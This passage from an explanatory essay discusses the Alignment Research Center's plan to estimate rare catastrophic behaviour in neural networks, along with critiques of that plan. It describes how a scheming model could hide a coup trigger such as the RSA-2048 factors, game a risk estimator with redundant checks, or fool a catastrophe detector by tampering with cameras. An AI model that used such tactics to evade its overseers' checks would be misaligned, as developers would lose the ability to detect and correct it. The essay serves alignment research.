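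None of this has gone beyond planning. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) had spent very little time on real data by 2026, though Winer says that work had become a series of bounded technical questions that nobody had got around to. Christiano lists explaining trained models and extending the methods to real-world data among ARC's remaining goals. The 2026 comment suggests that ARC could test its ideas about data fairly quickly, but only once it can explain networks in purely computational settings.

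## Objections to the possibility of a general theory

ARC's plan for real-world data depends on separating what a network has learned about the world from what it computes with that knowledge. Matolcsi, who worked on the theory for fifteen months, came to think the programme would most likely fail at this step. He left because he no longer believed in the larger plan, and ARC supported him in publishing his reasons.

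### Facts that have no explanation

Given the word "Barack", the language model GPT-2 continues with "Obama". The pairing has historical causes, including the 2008 election and the politics before it, but none of that history is in the weights. For anyone analysing the network, the fact that one word usually follows the other is just a feature of the training text. Matolcsi calls this an empirical regularity. The explainer (the program that searches for explanations) has to take it as given, so ARC's hope of explaining every phenomenon in a neural network can't be fulfilled as stated.

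It is hard to decide which regularities in the data an explainer should take as given. For example, "the model behaves well in tests whenever the prompt asks it to" describes a regularity, but taking it as given provides no evidence about whether the model is deceiving its testers, which is what the explainer was built to detect.

### Deciding what is worth explaining

In 2025 ARC planned to score explanations by how much of the important behaviour they accounted for, rather than draw a line between the two kinds of fact. The explainer would get a budget equal to some fraction of the compute used in training, and the search would find the easiest and most important pieces first. With luck, the explanation would cover everything that could hide deception by the time the budget ran out. Matolcsi calls the problem of using this budget well "capacity allocation", and he thinks nobody knows how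 to solve it.

A model might learn that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without learning a theory that connects them. Any explanation of its behaviour has to use both facts. By most standards, an explanation that derived both from gravity would be better, so a score that rewards good explanations pushes the explainer to rediscover Newton's theory, which the model never had. An explainer that searches for explanations the model lacks could use many times the compute used in training without finding anything relevant to deception.

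Matolcsi doubts that the problem can be solved by explaining only what the model itself knows, because he doubts that this means anything definite. ARC's small networks that find the second-largest number in a list, for example, have no evident "knowledge" to which the explanation could be limited. Explaining only the model's reasoning, and leaving out its picture of the world, wouldn't help either. The chance that a model will ever see its cue to attempt a coup depends on what it expects deployment to look like, and its reasoning may also contain many quirks that it couldn't explain.

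ARC also considered working backwards from the catastrophe. Suppose developers have a weaker, trusted model that can reliably identify catastrophic actions given enough time, but is far too slow to check every action the strong model takes. ARC could treat the strong model and this slow judge as one network, ask why the judge so rarely flags an action, and trace the answer back to the relevant parts of the strong model. Most of ARC's theoretical work in Matolcsi's last six months there assumed such a judge, but he says nobody had a plan for the tracing.

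The explainer would also have to start early, in pre-training, when a language model learns to predict text and acquires most of its abilities. The explanation would have to cover every ability that later training might draw on. A developer that builds new products on a two-year-old base model has no explanation from that period to start with. Matolcsi's understanding was that this could make the plan unworkable, and that ARC might have to ask the developer to train a new model from scratch.

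One defender of the plan answered him with an analogy to gradient descent, which trains networks by adjusting their weights in small steps to reduce their errors. Someone could have raised the same objections to training itself, pointing out that a model doesn't have enough weights to memorise every kind of falling fruit and asking how it would learn to compress apples and pears into a general rule but memorise the surname that goes with Barack. Developers never had to answer this, because reducing the error produced sensible trade-offs. An explainer that ran in parallel with training might treat "Obama" as a brute fact as much as training does. It would not treat deception that way, because deception is a means to some other end and training doesn't produce it as a brute fact.

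The analogy does show that nobody has to make these trade-offs by hand. But gradient descent makes them well because it measures success by prediction error, and a schemer that predicts well has no error to correct. As one participant in the same discussion replied, the explainer would have to use capacity to explain scheming, which doesn't affect training performance, while using none on everything else that doesn't affect it. The analogy doesn't supply a score that would favor this allocation.

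### Estimators with a compute budget

The 2026 comment by a researcher who had returned to ARC takes a different line. Instead of one estimator *G*(*X* | π), it proposes a family

$$G_m(X \mid \pi)$$

where *m* is the amount of computation the estimator may use. If *X* has no special structure, π can be empty, as it is for random networks. If *X* is a trained network, π is the single explanation learned during training, though a very specific question, one that takes *n* bits to state, may need about *n* extra bits of advice. Nobody has to rank the details of the network's behaviour by importance, because structure goes into π whether or not it matters.

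In 2025, ARC expected to accept some logical regularities as brute facts, without explanation, such as the rule of thumb that a queen in chess is worth nine pawns. That was alarming, because anyone who accepts the value of a queen as a brute fact could do the same with a model's honesty. ARC now holds that a purely computational system contains no brute facts, and that they enter only with data from the outside world. Given two chess programs, it should be possible to deduce how much losing a queen reduces one program's chance of winning, and to do so more accurately than by playing many games.

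I think this answers the capacity objection for computational systems, or at least replaces a vague problem with a more precise one.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) no longer has to say which behaviour matters, but it does have to distinguish structure from noise. It also can't blame an unexplained result on the data. ARC concedes that it has no "periodic table" of the types of structure, no good way of encoding them, and no complete understanding of what to do once someone points a structure out.

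With real data, the problem of capacity allocation arises again in choosing which facts about the world to model. ARC would learn whatever helps predict the network's training loss. This handles the example of the apples and the Moon fairly well. The model of the data would contain both facts, and it would not be pushed to include Newton's theory unless the theory made prediction easier, in which case the network might well have found it too.

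The comment's answer on learned facts is that explanations should rest on the simplest possible facts about the data. "Obama follows Barack" takes up a tiny part of a model's weights, while "this model always behaves well," read as a claim about where inputs come from, is about as complicated as the model itself. That claim would mean the world draws inputs at random and discards any on which the model misbehaves, a hypothesis no sensible learning method would settle on.

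That works for inputs that come from outside. It seems less reliable for an AI agent that spends days reading files it wrote itself, because facts about those inputs are partly facts about the agent. Matolcsi raised a related worry that an agent's success may depend on a Python interpreter, the contents of the internet, or human nature. ARC would learn facts such as "the calculator gives correct answers" from data and take them as given.

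Human behavior is a harder case because we explain it by people's goals. For example, we explain the food on a shop's shelves by saying that competent staff have the job of putting it there. Matolcsi points out that this kind of explanation would be disastrous for an AI guarding a diamond. "It is competent and wants the camera to show a diamond" fits both an honest guard and one that has tampered with the camera. The 2026 comment agrees with him about the case where the AI builds another AI to do the job. ARC promises nothing about the second AI, and the first would be as unsure of it as the developers are.

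The reply therefore answers the objection about capacity allocation inside a computation, provided that someone can find π, but it only narrows the objection about learned facts. ARC has conceded that the second objection is important. In 2025 one of its researchers first suggested that a formal framework for networks would be valuable even without an answer about real data. After talking to colleagues, the researcher told Matolcsi that he was basically right, since any model with a realistic alignment problem will have learned from such data. The only exception they could think of was a formally defined catastrophe on a formally defined input distribution, which they didn't find compelling.

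Matolcsi has said he would be extremely surprised if a single method explained several networks trained on different algorithmic tasks, and that this would give him hope for realistic models. He would be less impressed by a method that explained only the networks that find the second-largest number. ARC has not yet done either.

### The charge of overreach

Dmitry Vaintrob, a mathematician who spent about three months at ARC on a work trial, had a more basic complaint. He liked the people and much of their day-to-day research, but he thought the theory behind it rested on a motte-and-bailey fallacy, in which someone argues for a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged. The bold claim was that a single formal language could contain both statistical reasoning and proof. The modest one was that simple statistical assumptions, such as independence, work surprisingly often, in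 number theory as well as in models of epidemics. He saw the twin prime argument as a place where logic and statistics happen to overlap, much as chemistry and information theory both apply to DNA but remain separate subjects.

By 2025 he had partly taken this back. A conversation with Scott Aaronson persuaded him that the no-coincidence principle raises a question that belongs to both fields. For example, almost no random circuit with many inputs has the property that it never outputs 00000. One possible reason for a circuit to have this property is statistical. If the last output bit depends on only three input bits, there are eight cases, and a random rule gives 1 in all of them with probability 1/256, which is not so rare. Another possible reason is purely logical. Part of the circuit might search for counterexamples to the Riemann hypothesis, with the circuit able to output 00000 only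 if it finds one. A complete account of why circuits have this property would have to deal with both kinds of reason.

When Vaintrob chose that example, nobody knew whether the hypothesis was true. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* (2026) describes the proof that Alpöge and Claude produced on 20 November, which is 17 million lines long in the proof language Lean. Two independent groups confirmed it the next day. The episode suits ARC rather well, because treating the values of the Liouville function as coin flips gives a reason to believe the hypothesis in a sentence or two, and mathematicians had that reason long before the proof.

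Vaintrob also expects any sufficiently ambitious version of "everything happens for a reason" to turn out false or unprovable. By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, any sufficiently rich and consistent formal system leaves some true statements unprovable, so some reasons will remain unknown. Cryptographers can also build circuits whose odd behaviour has a reason that nobody could find without a secret key. ARC has partial replies to both points. It never asked for proofs, and it hopes to avoid the problem of hidden keys by watching training.

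He had also sketched an argument to Matolcsi that, under some assumptions, logic with heuristic arguments added is just ordinary logic with some extra axioms. He doesn't regard this as fatal, since the study of whole-number equations can also encode all of logic and still has useful methods of its own. But he thinks the twin primes are a misleading way to promote the field, and he wanted ARC to spend less time on universal questions and more on what one can say about a particular system under particular assumptions. He also found ARC's results at that point too thin to show that the field was productive. The later estimators for random networks are close to what he asked for.

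A commenter on the Alignment Research Center's overview of its research similarly asked for a less ambitious and more collaborative programme that would test the assumptions behind mechanistic analysis, instead of treating one approach as the foundation of a "universal theory of interpretability". ARC replied that this was probably the best critique of the agenda it had read since starting work on heuristic explanations.

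Some readers of the 2022 paper by Christiano and colleagues couldn't tell what the theory was for. One wrote that the paper's main contribution was a set of open problems, and that it gave little reason to think the answers would be useful or interesting. The uses in machine learning appeared only briefly, in the last appendix, so anyone who left other work to join would be deferring to a vision that ARC had not yet published. ARC agreed that this was a reasonable reaction. It had concentrated on finding an estimator because it saw that as the main technical risk, and it said the most straightforward use would be to train a model to reduce its estimated chance of catastrophe.

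The matching sampling principle has since addressed much of this complaint. It sets a test that a method can clearly fail, unlike the axioms and the accuracy condition that ARC rejected. However, "mechanistic" remains undefined, so whether a method passes depends partly on ARC's judgement.

### Whether explanations exist

The remaining doubts concern the two bets in Christiano's *Returning to ARC*. The first is that explanations exist, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding them is not much harder than finding the phenomena they explain, to which he gives less than even odds.

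Christiano defends the first bet by arguing that neural networks differ only in size from the computations that physicists and mathematicians have learned to predict. Nobody can yet predict a large network in the same way. For example, we can measure what fraction of random mathematics problems GPT-5.6 solves, but nobody can deduce that fraction from its weights. Christiano believes that this is possible in principle, and that such predictions would agree with experiment as well as those in number theory do.

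The most awkward case for a general theory is the Hadamard conjecture. A Hadamard matrix is a square table of +1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their positions. Apart from sizes 1 and 2, such tables can exist only at sizes divisible by 4, and the conjecture is that they exist at every such size. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expect it to be true. Matolcsi reports that ARC looked for a simple argument for it and couldn't find one, so ARC has to hold that the conjecture is either false or has a simple explanation that everyone has missed. He was also unsure about two proven theorems, the Basel problem and Jacobi's four-square theorem, whose simplest explanations may be longer than their statements.

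The Hadamard conjecture is still open. In *Recent progress in the construction of Hadamard matrices*, Egan, Kotsireas and colleagues (2026) checked matrices announced in August for the last twelve unsettled sizes below 2,000. They also list 95 sizes up to 10,000 with no known Hadamard matrix, the smallest of which is 2,396.

A rough count shows why the Hadamard conjecture resists a heuristic argument. Size 668 was the smallest open case for about twenty years. If we treat each pair of rows in a random table of that size as independent of the others, the expected number of Hadamard matrices is below 10^−100,000. But the count changes if the table consists of four blocks in which every row is the row above shifted by one place, and the blocks are arranged in a standard pattern. Egan and colleagues find this pattern, with some variations, in all twelve new matrices. Four sequences of 167 signs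 then determine the whole table, which allows about 10²⁰¹ possibilities. They have to satisfy 83 conditions, each with a chance of about 6%, so about 10¹⁰⁰ of them should work.

This count is a decent short reason to expect a matrix of size 668, and it also explains why searching at random is hopeless. It doesn't extend to the whole conjecture, because above a size of about 170,000 it predicts no matrices of this design, and other known constructions reach only some of the larger sizes. Perhaps there is a better argument, or perhaps the conjecture fails at some huge size that no one will ever search. Either would be consistent with the no-coincidence principle, so this example can't refute it.

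### The cost of finding them

The hope for the second bet also rests on history. Mathematicians found thousands of phenomena by hand and managed to explain them the same way. Gradient descent now finds much more complicated phenomena, so perhaps it could also find the explanations if the search were set up properly. This is a guess about how the effort of finding phenomena and the effort of explaining them grow, and the history of human mathematics is weak evidence about models with a trillion weights.

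One commenter on *Returning to ARC* said that it sounded like a bet on P = NP, the claim that a computer can quickly find any solution it can quickly check. ARC replied that its bet might well fail but has nothing to do with P = NP. That seems right, because ARC doesn't need to explain arbitrary computations from scratch. It only needs to keep pace with the training that produced a network, and it can watch that training happen. ARC says it is prepared to give up on any of its methods that doesn't scale as well as training does.

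A person would have to write the explanation for a conventional chess program by hand, which ARC conjectures would be not much harder than writing the program. If a neural network that plays chess sometimes chose to play badly, the output would not contain the word "trying", but the estimated chance of winning would fall in exactly those games.

None of this exists yet, even for most of the small AlgZoo networks. One participant in the discussion said that a private tool already computes these networks' accuracy exactly from their weights, including 95.3019% for the 432-weight network, with no discrepancy from the sampled figure. Sampling error would normally make a deduced accuracy differ from a sampled one in the later digits, so the tool has probably sorted the observed errors into categories instead of predicting how many there would be.

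Another commenter doubted that the facts that matter for alignment are inside the computation. They argued that following an instruction to the letter can be helpful, negligent or manipulative, depending on what the person wanted and what else was going on, and that the weights don't determine which. ARC's closest reply, to a different question, was that it is working for now on phenomena with exact definitions, and has only a partial answer for those without them, such as "the diamond is really there". The objection limits what a theory of explanation would be useful for, but it isn't a reason to think such a theory is impossible.

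Christiano estimates about a 10% chance that ARC will achieve its most ambitious goals before AI systems broadly outperform people and make its researchers' work obsolete. The goals are to find explanations of trained models automatically and efficiently, including models trained on real-world data, and to use the explanations to answer questions that can't be answered by sampling. He sees the work as a backup in case existing alignment methods break down, which he thinks is 20–30% likely. Counting smaller benefits along the way, he thinks ARC's work over the next few years might reduce the risk of an AI takeover from, say, 20% to 19.6%.

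Matolcsi recalls that people at ARC usually gave the ambitious plan a 10–20% chance of success, while he puts it at about zero. He admits to being nervous about that estimate, and says that with stakes this high, he would have stayed if he had thought the chance was any larger.

Christiano also thinks that if the plan is going to fail, there is a significant probability that ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months, by about the middle of 2027. In a footnote, *Returning to ARC* makes one of ARC's bolder conjectures, that for every problem, mechanistic estimates improve faster than the best empirical method as the compute budget grows. This conjecture is already in doubt, because a counterexample that Hilton and colleagues published in December disproves a closely related claim, though not the matching sampling principle itself.

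## Training a model against the estimated risk

ARC wants developers to make a model safer by training it against its estimated chance of catastrophe, adjusting the weights in small steps so that the estimate falls. In the comments on *Returning to ARC*, Christiano contrasts this with the usual approach, in which developers train a model on situations they can stage and adjust the training process in the hope that it behaves as well elsewhere. ARC would instead make the loss function, the quantity that training minimizes, account for behaviour in situations that nobody can stage. Christiano thinks this would probably work even if every capable model learned "training-gaming", which means doing whatever it expects training to reward.

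### A contest over the estimate

The scheme needs a catastrophe detector *C*, which developers could assemble from copies of a capable language model that investigate each output together. An attacker, which searches for input distributions *D*, then competes with the training of the model *M*:

$$\min_M \; \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\,[\,C(M(x))\,]$$

The inner part finds the distribution on which the current model does worst, and the outer part looks for the model that does best on its own worst distribution. Training would replace the expected value with the estimator's estimate, *G*(𝔼[*C*(*M*(*x*))] | π), and update the explanation π as the weights change.

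A model that refused every request would have a low estimated risk, so developers also have to keep training *M* to be useful. The Alignment Research Center assumes that some useful model almost never sets off the detector, *C*. Developers can't simply run *C* on every output after release and block the ones it flags, because *C* may be much slower than *M*, and because blocking an action in an emergency could be catastrophic if there is no safe alternative.

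If *D* is a finite list of inputs, the estimate is exact, but it stays at zero until the attacker puts a catastrophic input on the list, so the scheme amounts to adversarial training. In ARC's simplest alternative, *D* is a bell curve over the network's input numbers, and the estimator approximates the values in every later layer with a bell curve too. The attacker moves the centre and changes the spread of *D* to raise the estimate, and training then changes the weights to lower it. The estimate can respond to a failure even if no input that causes it has been found.

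Wu and colleagues expect a model trained this way to generalize very differently. With a good estimate, training would penalize a dangerous event at every step, even if the event was too rare to occur in ordinary training.

### Inputs that nobody can produce

A model might behave well until it sees an input that its developers can't create. Christiano's example of such an input is the factors of RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number made by multiplying two secret primes. Checking a proposed pair of factors takes one multiplication, but finding them would take far more computing power than the developers have. In Matolcsi's 2025 post on low-probability estimation, humanity eventually has enough computing power to factor the number, and the model launches a coup that day.

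Random guessing won't find this trigger, because each of the two primes has 1,024 binary digits, and a random number of that length has about a 2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸ chance of being either one.

ARC therefore wants *D* to be able to describe inputs that nobody can sample. "A news report containing two primes whose product is RSA-2048" is a precise description, even though nobody can write the report. A good enough estimator could use *D* to establish that the product equals RSA-2048, and the weights to establish that the model multiplies the two numbers and compares the result with RSA-2048. It could then deduce, without the primes' digits, that the comparison succeeds and *C* fires nearly every time. Training would then have a high estimated probability to reduce.

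The matching sampling principle wouldn't guarantee such an estimator, because it covers only distributions that somebody can sample. Drawing random numbers and estimating how often the model misbehaves when they happen to be the right factors wouldn't solve this. That rate is a ratio of two probabilities no larger than about 10⁻³⁰⁸, and an estimator can satisfy the principle while returning 0 for both.

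Someone also has to think of RSA-2048 as a possible trigger, and a model could instead wait for a news event that it has predicted and its developers haven't. ARC hopes to understand the inputs "as well as the AI system" does, so that if a model expects a certain input, the estimate takes that expectation into account.

Matolcsi thinks that any distribution developers construct ahead of time will inevitably give the correct factors an astronomically low probability. The trigger's contribution to the estimate would then be too small to distinguish from noise, and training would probably leave the plan intact. Training on the logarithm of the estimate would give small probabilities more weight, but it wouldn't solve this. If other routes to catastrophe have a total probability of 10⁻⁴⁰, removing the trigger changes the total by about one part in 10²⁶⁸. ARC acknowledged the problem, but Matolcsi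 knew of no proposed solution.

Christiano's comments suggest a way to use the estimator without having to imagine the trigger in advance. While the model is working, developers could estimate how likely an investigation is to find something horribly wrong. He expects this probability to spike when a model starts trying to take over. On the day somebody publishes the factors, they would be in the model's input, so the estimator could use them. The estimate would miss a takeover that an investigation wouldn't notice. Developers could instead ask what a much larger investigation would find with every AI system shut down, which Christiano thinks would achieve most of what ARC wants but is "far from bulletproof". The warning would also come late, since the model would still have its plan.

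### Training a small network without samples

ARC has published one experiment in training against a mechanistic estimate, and it involved neither a detector nor an adversary. Wu and colleagues used their cumulant method for distillation, in which a "student" network learns to copy a "teacher". The teacher was a random ReLU network. Both networks had 16 inputs, 16 outputs and four hidden layers, with 16 neurons per hidden layer in the teacher and 8 in the student. The loss was the average squared difference between the two networks' outputs on normally distributed inputs.

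To estimate the loss from the weights, the experimenters treated teacher and student as two halves of one network that receives the same input twice. For a teacher output *A* and the matching student output *B*,

$$\mathbb{E}[(A-B)^2] = (\mathbb{E}[A]-\mathbb{E}[B])^2 + \mathrm{Var}(A) + \mathrm{Var}(B) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(A,B)$$

so means and covariances are enough. The average variance of an output was 0.23. A student that copied such an output exactly would have a loss of 0.23 + 0.23 − 2 × 0.23 = 0. An estimator that followed the two networks separately would miss the covariance and put the loss at 0.46.

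Wu and colleagues trained one student on this estimate and another by ordinary stochastic gradient descent with 36 random inputs per step, which takes about the same amount of arithmetic as a step on the estimate. Each run lasted 256 steps, with the step size tuned separately. Both students learned to match some of the teacher's behaviour, but training on the estimate was slightly less efficient.

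One possible reason is that the cumulant method has good guarantees only for random networks, and the student stops being random once training begins. Another is that the cumulant method's errors aren't random, so they can push the weights in the same wrong direction at every step. Sampling errors vary from step to step and largely cancel, so the average of 256 independent errors is typically about a sixteenth the size of one. For longer training runs, Wu and colleagues suggest treating the weights as a structured part that training has selected plus a random remainder.

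The experiment shows that a model can be trained against such an estimate with close to the usual amount of compute. It provides little evidence about larger networks, where the cumulant method is more accurate but copying a random teacher can be much harder. It also doesn't test rare events, where an estimator should have the greatest advantage. Wu and colleagues credit Fischer and colleagues with earlier training of this kind. In 2022, Fischer and colleagues trained small models on tasks such as recognising handwritten digits, using a version that focused on means and covariances.

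### Lowering the estimate without lowering the risk

Training favours any change that lowers the estimate, including one that only makes the estimator less accurate. Matolcsi worries that a model could therefore end up with a tiny estimated risk while its real risk stays the same.

The Alignment Research Center gives an example of a blind spot that training could exploit. A network scrambles its input into a single bit, computes the same bit again in the next layer, and outputs 1 if the two agree, which they always do. But an estimator that describes the network one layer at a time does not track where the first bit came from, so it treats the two as independent coin flips and estimates a 50% chance that they agree.

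Now suppose a model makes 100 such comparisons before a catastrophic action and goes ahead only if they all succeed. The comparisons don't affect its behaviour, but they divide the estimated risk by 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰.

ARC hopes that a better estimator would detect the repeated calculation, which requires modelling the whole network at once. But if the estimator allows combinations of activations that no input could produce, a model that checks its own consistency will seem likely to fail checks that it always passes. If the estimator allows only possible combinations, its estimate can't rise above zero unless it has in effect found a catastrophic input. ARC's tentative answer is to keep summary statistics, such as averages and covariances, without requiring that any actual distribution has them.

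Cumulant propagation works in roughly this way, but it can miss structure that training creates. The "train and explain" version of the matching sampling principle would help if true, because it requires one estimator to be accurate for every training algorithm, including one designed to lower that estimator's output. But in ARC's scheme, training uses the explanation at every step, so the explaining algorithm would have to explain a process that includes itself. The principle as stated doesn't address this.

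### A detector that can be fooled

Even a perfect estimator would measure only how often *C* fires. If *M* is more capable than *C*, it may find a catastrophic action that *C* classifies as safe. ARC would give the weaker model inside *C* several advantages, such as more time to think, the chance to question *M* about each part of its proposal, and permission to run its own experiments. *C* could also flag anything it doesn't understand.

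The detector *C* doesn't have to be reliable. ARC's example is an AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of cameras. Suppose *C* notices only one in a trillion skilled attempts to tamper with the cameras. An estimator could pick up that small chance, and training could reduce it. ARC thinks this might produce a guard that protects the cameras even if training included no examples of skilled tampering. The approach fails if *C* has no chance of noticing some attack and the model knows which attack that is.

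False alarms could also defeat the scheme. *C* may misclassify some harmless actions as catastrophes, just as image classifiers mislabel some specially altered pictures. If harmless models trigger these errors more often than a deceptive model mistakes a test for real use, we can't use the estimate to distinguish harmless models from deceptive ones.

ARC has put little work into better detectors because it thinks estimation is more likely to fail. Winer thinks the most neglected part of the agenda is the broader question of what developers should train a model to want.

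### Looking good for the wrong reason

ARC proposes mechanistic anomaly detection for cases where a detector is fooled. The method looks for outputs that seem good for an unusual reason. *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* introduces it with the example of a system that predicts what the cameras in a diamond vault will show. (ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to reveal what it knows.) The developers want to tell whether the system predicts that the diamond will stay in the vault or that somebody will make it look that way.

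The explanation would come from cases where nobody could have tampered with the cameras, so it would depend on the diamond being there. If an AI later steals the diamond and tampers with the cameras, the old explanation would no longer account for the camera footage.

To use this in training, let *A*(*x*) be 1 if *C* passes the model's output for an unusual reason, and 0 otherwise. The contest becomes

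$$\min_M \; \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\,\big[\max\{C(M(x)),\,A(x)\}\big]$$

The quantity in brackets is 0 only if the detector passes the output for the usual reason. ARC would still have to make *C* strong enough that the model could fool it only by deliberately thinking about how to do so. That thinking would be the unusual reason for *A* to detect.

In Filan's 2023 interview with Mark Xu, the hope was that a formal theory of heuristic arguments would define a mechanistic anomaly mathematically. Winer writes in a 2026 overview for the Alignment Research Center (ARC) that nobody has turned the idea into a well-defined conjecture, "let alone provided serious evidence for it". Winer can't say how it would work and doubts that anyone else at ARC can, although many colleagues are still optimistic. If it worked, it would solve both deceptive alignment and reward hacking, in which a model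 earns reward by exploiting flaws in how developers measure success. But ARC has mostly set the idea aside while it works on explaining why models perform well at all.

*MAD Agenda*, an undated research plan from outside ARC, posted on a personal website, aims to define the problem and propose conjectures that mathematicians could prove or refute. Until someone settles on a definition, nobody will know how to specify the program *A* in the formula.

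### What counts as the usual reason

Matolcsi's *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025) questions whether "the usual reason" has a workable definition. He imagines a robber sending a swarm of nanobots to take the diamond, and the AI building its own swarm to shoot them down. The diamond never leaves the vault, but nothing like this happened in the original examples. It's hard to see how a definition could count this as the usual reason the diamond appears safe and still flag doctored cameras as unusual.

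His colleagues agreed that such false alarms would happen, but he expected more of them, perhaps whenever a robber used a new kind of drill. He wasn't sure the disagreement was meaningful, since no algorithm existed to settle it.

ARC's proposed solution relies on tampering being fragile. If the AI defends the diamond honestly, deleting half its actions may let the robber succeed, but every camera will show the same empty vault. If the AI is tampering, deleting half its actions may leave one camera showing the diamond and another showing that it is gone. So developers could use a predictor to find what the cameras would show after only some of the actions, and treat contradictions between cameras as evidence of tampering.

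Matolcsi thinks this is clever, but doubts that it solves the problem:

- The number of subsets grows exponentially. With 40 actions there are about a trillion to check, though he expects that some efficient search would avoid this.
- If the AI hires people to tamper, deleting the hiring leaves the cameras alone, and keeping it leads to complete tampering. Neither gives a contradictory picture. ARC might delete parts of the explanation instead of actions, but he never understood what the predictor should show after someone deletes "gravity is constant".
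- If the robber is the one tampering, an honest AI has to defend every camera. Deleting half of its defences also gives a contradictory picture, so the method would accuse an innocent guard. ARC had no solution to this.

He is more hopeful about simpler experiments that disturb a model's inputs or activations to look for signs of deception, but he doesn't see why these experiments need heuristic explanations.

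Anomaly detection might also miss deceptive alignment, the case that worries ARC most. A deceptively aligned model may behave well in training because this helps it gain power later, and then betray its developers for the same reason. A broad definition of the model's usual reasons would treat the betrayal as normal, while a narrow one would flag harmless behaviour in new situations.

ARC often studied a simpler version, safe distillation, which avoids the problem of defining an anomaly. Developers have a slow model *T* that they trust and a fast model *U* that they don't, and an anomaly is any input on which the two would give different answers. The task is to detect anomalies in about the time *U* takes to run, without running *T*. Matolcsi doubts that ARC could do even this by matching parts of *U* to parts of *T*. If *U* is a strong neural chess player and *T* searches every possible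 continuation of the game, the two may often choose the same move, but he can't imagine which parts of the network would correspond to which parts of the search.

### Whether the estimate is possible at all

Matolcsi worries most that useful low-probability estimation may be impossible. His test question is how likely ChatGPT is, given ten random words from a dictionary, to write at least 100 words ending in "I want to kill you". A story could reach that ending in so many unlikely ways that he doesn't see how anyone could add up their probabilities. If the model can search the internet while it writes, the answer also depends on what it finds there.

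When he wrote this, ARC's only results were a method that did worse than importance sampling and a theorem about a toy problem. The later work on rare events in random networks weakens his complaint about the lack of results, but his question about ChatGPT is far harder to answer.

ARC agrees that accurate estimates are intractable in general, since the problem is at least NP-hard, but thinks rougher ones may be enough to detect a model that misbehaves on purpose. Suppose a model acts catastrophically on any input that satisfies a 3-SAT formula with 400 clauses of three variables each. Finding such an input may be infeasible, but treating the clauses as independent gives an estimated probability of (7/8)⁴⁰⁰, or about 6 × 10⁻²⁴, which is exactly the average probability over random formulas. If training selected a formula that is easier to satisfy than independence implies, the estimate would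 be too low unless the explanation built during training included that fact.

ARC's standard is that the estimate should be as good as the model's knowledge. Matolcsi spent a year at ARC trying to understand this standard and still can't explain it. That knowledge might be a probability that a scheming model uses in its plans, such as its guess at how often its signal to attack will appear. But developers would find that probability by reading the model's reasoning on a single occasion, which is the problem of eliciting latent knowledge again. Following probabilities through the layers of a network doesn't obviously help with this.

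The standard also limits what the estimates can predict about ordinary use. Suppose a model misbehaves only on prompts that are extremely untrue, unnecessary and unkind, and that each property appears in 2 of 10,000 test prompts. Treating the properties as independent gives a probability of 8 × 10⁻¹². If the same prompts tend to have all three, the true figure could be as high as 2 in 10,000, or 25 million times greater. This correlation depends on the people who write the prompts, and it can't be inferred from the weights if the model hasn't learned it. Matolcsi accepts that ARC can't be expected to do better, but concludes that the method wouldn't be much use for predicting everyday misbehaviour.

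He is more optimistic about using a rough estimate purely as a training signal. An attacker could search for distributions that raise the estimate, and training could lower it on each one. This might remove triggers that are too rare for a red team to find, or that a scheming model has deliberately hidden. He thinks experiments with much simpler tools than ARC has in mind could be fairly useful. Developers would only need the real risk to fall along with the estimate, though they couldn't use the estimate to say how much risk was left.

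## The strength of the assurance compared with regret theorems

Even if ARC's plan worked, it would give developers an estimate of a model's risk, not a proof that the risk was low. Learning theory, the mathematical study of how well a learner can do with limited experience, typically proves regret bounds, limits on how much worse a learner does over time than the best strategy available to it. Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician at the Technion in Israel, wants to base AI safety on theorems of this kind.

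### Regret at the slot machines

The standard example is a row of slot machines, which researchers call a bandit problem. In each round the learner pulls one lever and receives a reward between 0 and 1. Each machine has a fixed average reward, which the learner doesn't know. If μ* is the average of the best machine and *r_t* is the reward in round *t*, the regret after *T* rounds is

$$R(T) = T\mu^* - \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\Big]$$

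With *K* machines and *T* rounds, a good algorithm keeps the regret to about √(*KT*), up to a constant factor, whatever the machines' average payouts are. For 10 machines and 10,000 rounds, that is about 316. If the best machine pays 0.6 on average, a player who knew which machine was best would expect 6,000 in total, and the learner can expect roughly 5,700.

The square root comes from the same statistics that limit sampling. Measuring an average to within ε takes about 1/ε² pulls, so with 1,000 pulls on each machine the learner can detect differences of about 0.03. A learner that always played a machine 0.03 worse than the best would lose about 300 over the 10,000 rounds. Playing a machine that is 0.2 worse loses more per pull, but a few dozen pulls are enough to rule it out, for a total loss of perhaps 5 or 10. The largest losses come from differences just too small to detect in time,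 and no algorithm can avoid losses of that order in the worst case.

A performance guarantee is also a safety guarantee if the reward measures safety. *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety* gives the deliberately silly example of scoring a system on not killing anyone. A theorem that guarantees a good score then guarantees that the system won't kill too many people. Kosoy writes down such requirements precisely and looks for algorithms that provably meet them, whereas most safety researchers start with a type of algorithm and look for ways to make it safe.

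### When the true environment is missing

The slot-machine bound assumes that the averages never change. Every regret theorem makes a similar assumption, that the real environment belongs to a set of possible environments called the hypothesis class. If it doesn't, which theorists call non-realizability, the theorem guarantees nothing.

No AI system could have the whole world in its hypothesis class. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) points out that an exact description of the physical world would have far too many states for the system to compute with. A system with a complete model of the world would also have a model of itself, and could then do the opposite of whatever the model predicted. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* also cites no-free-lunch theorems, by which a learner cannot treat all environments as equally likely,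 or even treat all of them as possible.

A learner that does well across a broad class of environments may not behave sensibly outside it. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, which Matolcsi wrote in 2023 before he joined ARC, gives an example. Action X has a loss of 0 and action Y has a loss of 1. After each action the learner sees a 0 or a 1, which doesn't affect the loss. In every environment in its hypothesis class, the chance of seeing a 1 depends only on the current action.

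Suppose a policy plays Y as long as the observations alternate 0, 1, 0, 1, and switches permanently to X when the pattern breaks. Under every hypothesis in the class the pattern soon breaks, so the policy wastes only about two rounds on average and has almost no regret. In an environment that alternates forever, it incurs a loss of 1 in every round. Adding that environment to the class fixes this case, but another policy could have the same flaw for some other sequence that the class lacks.

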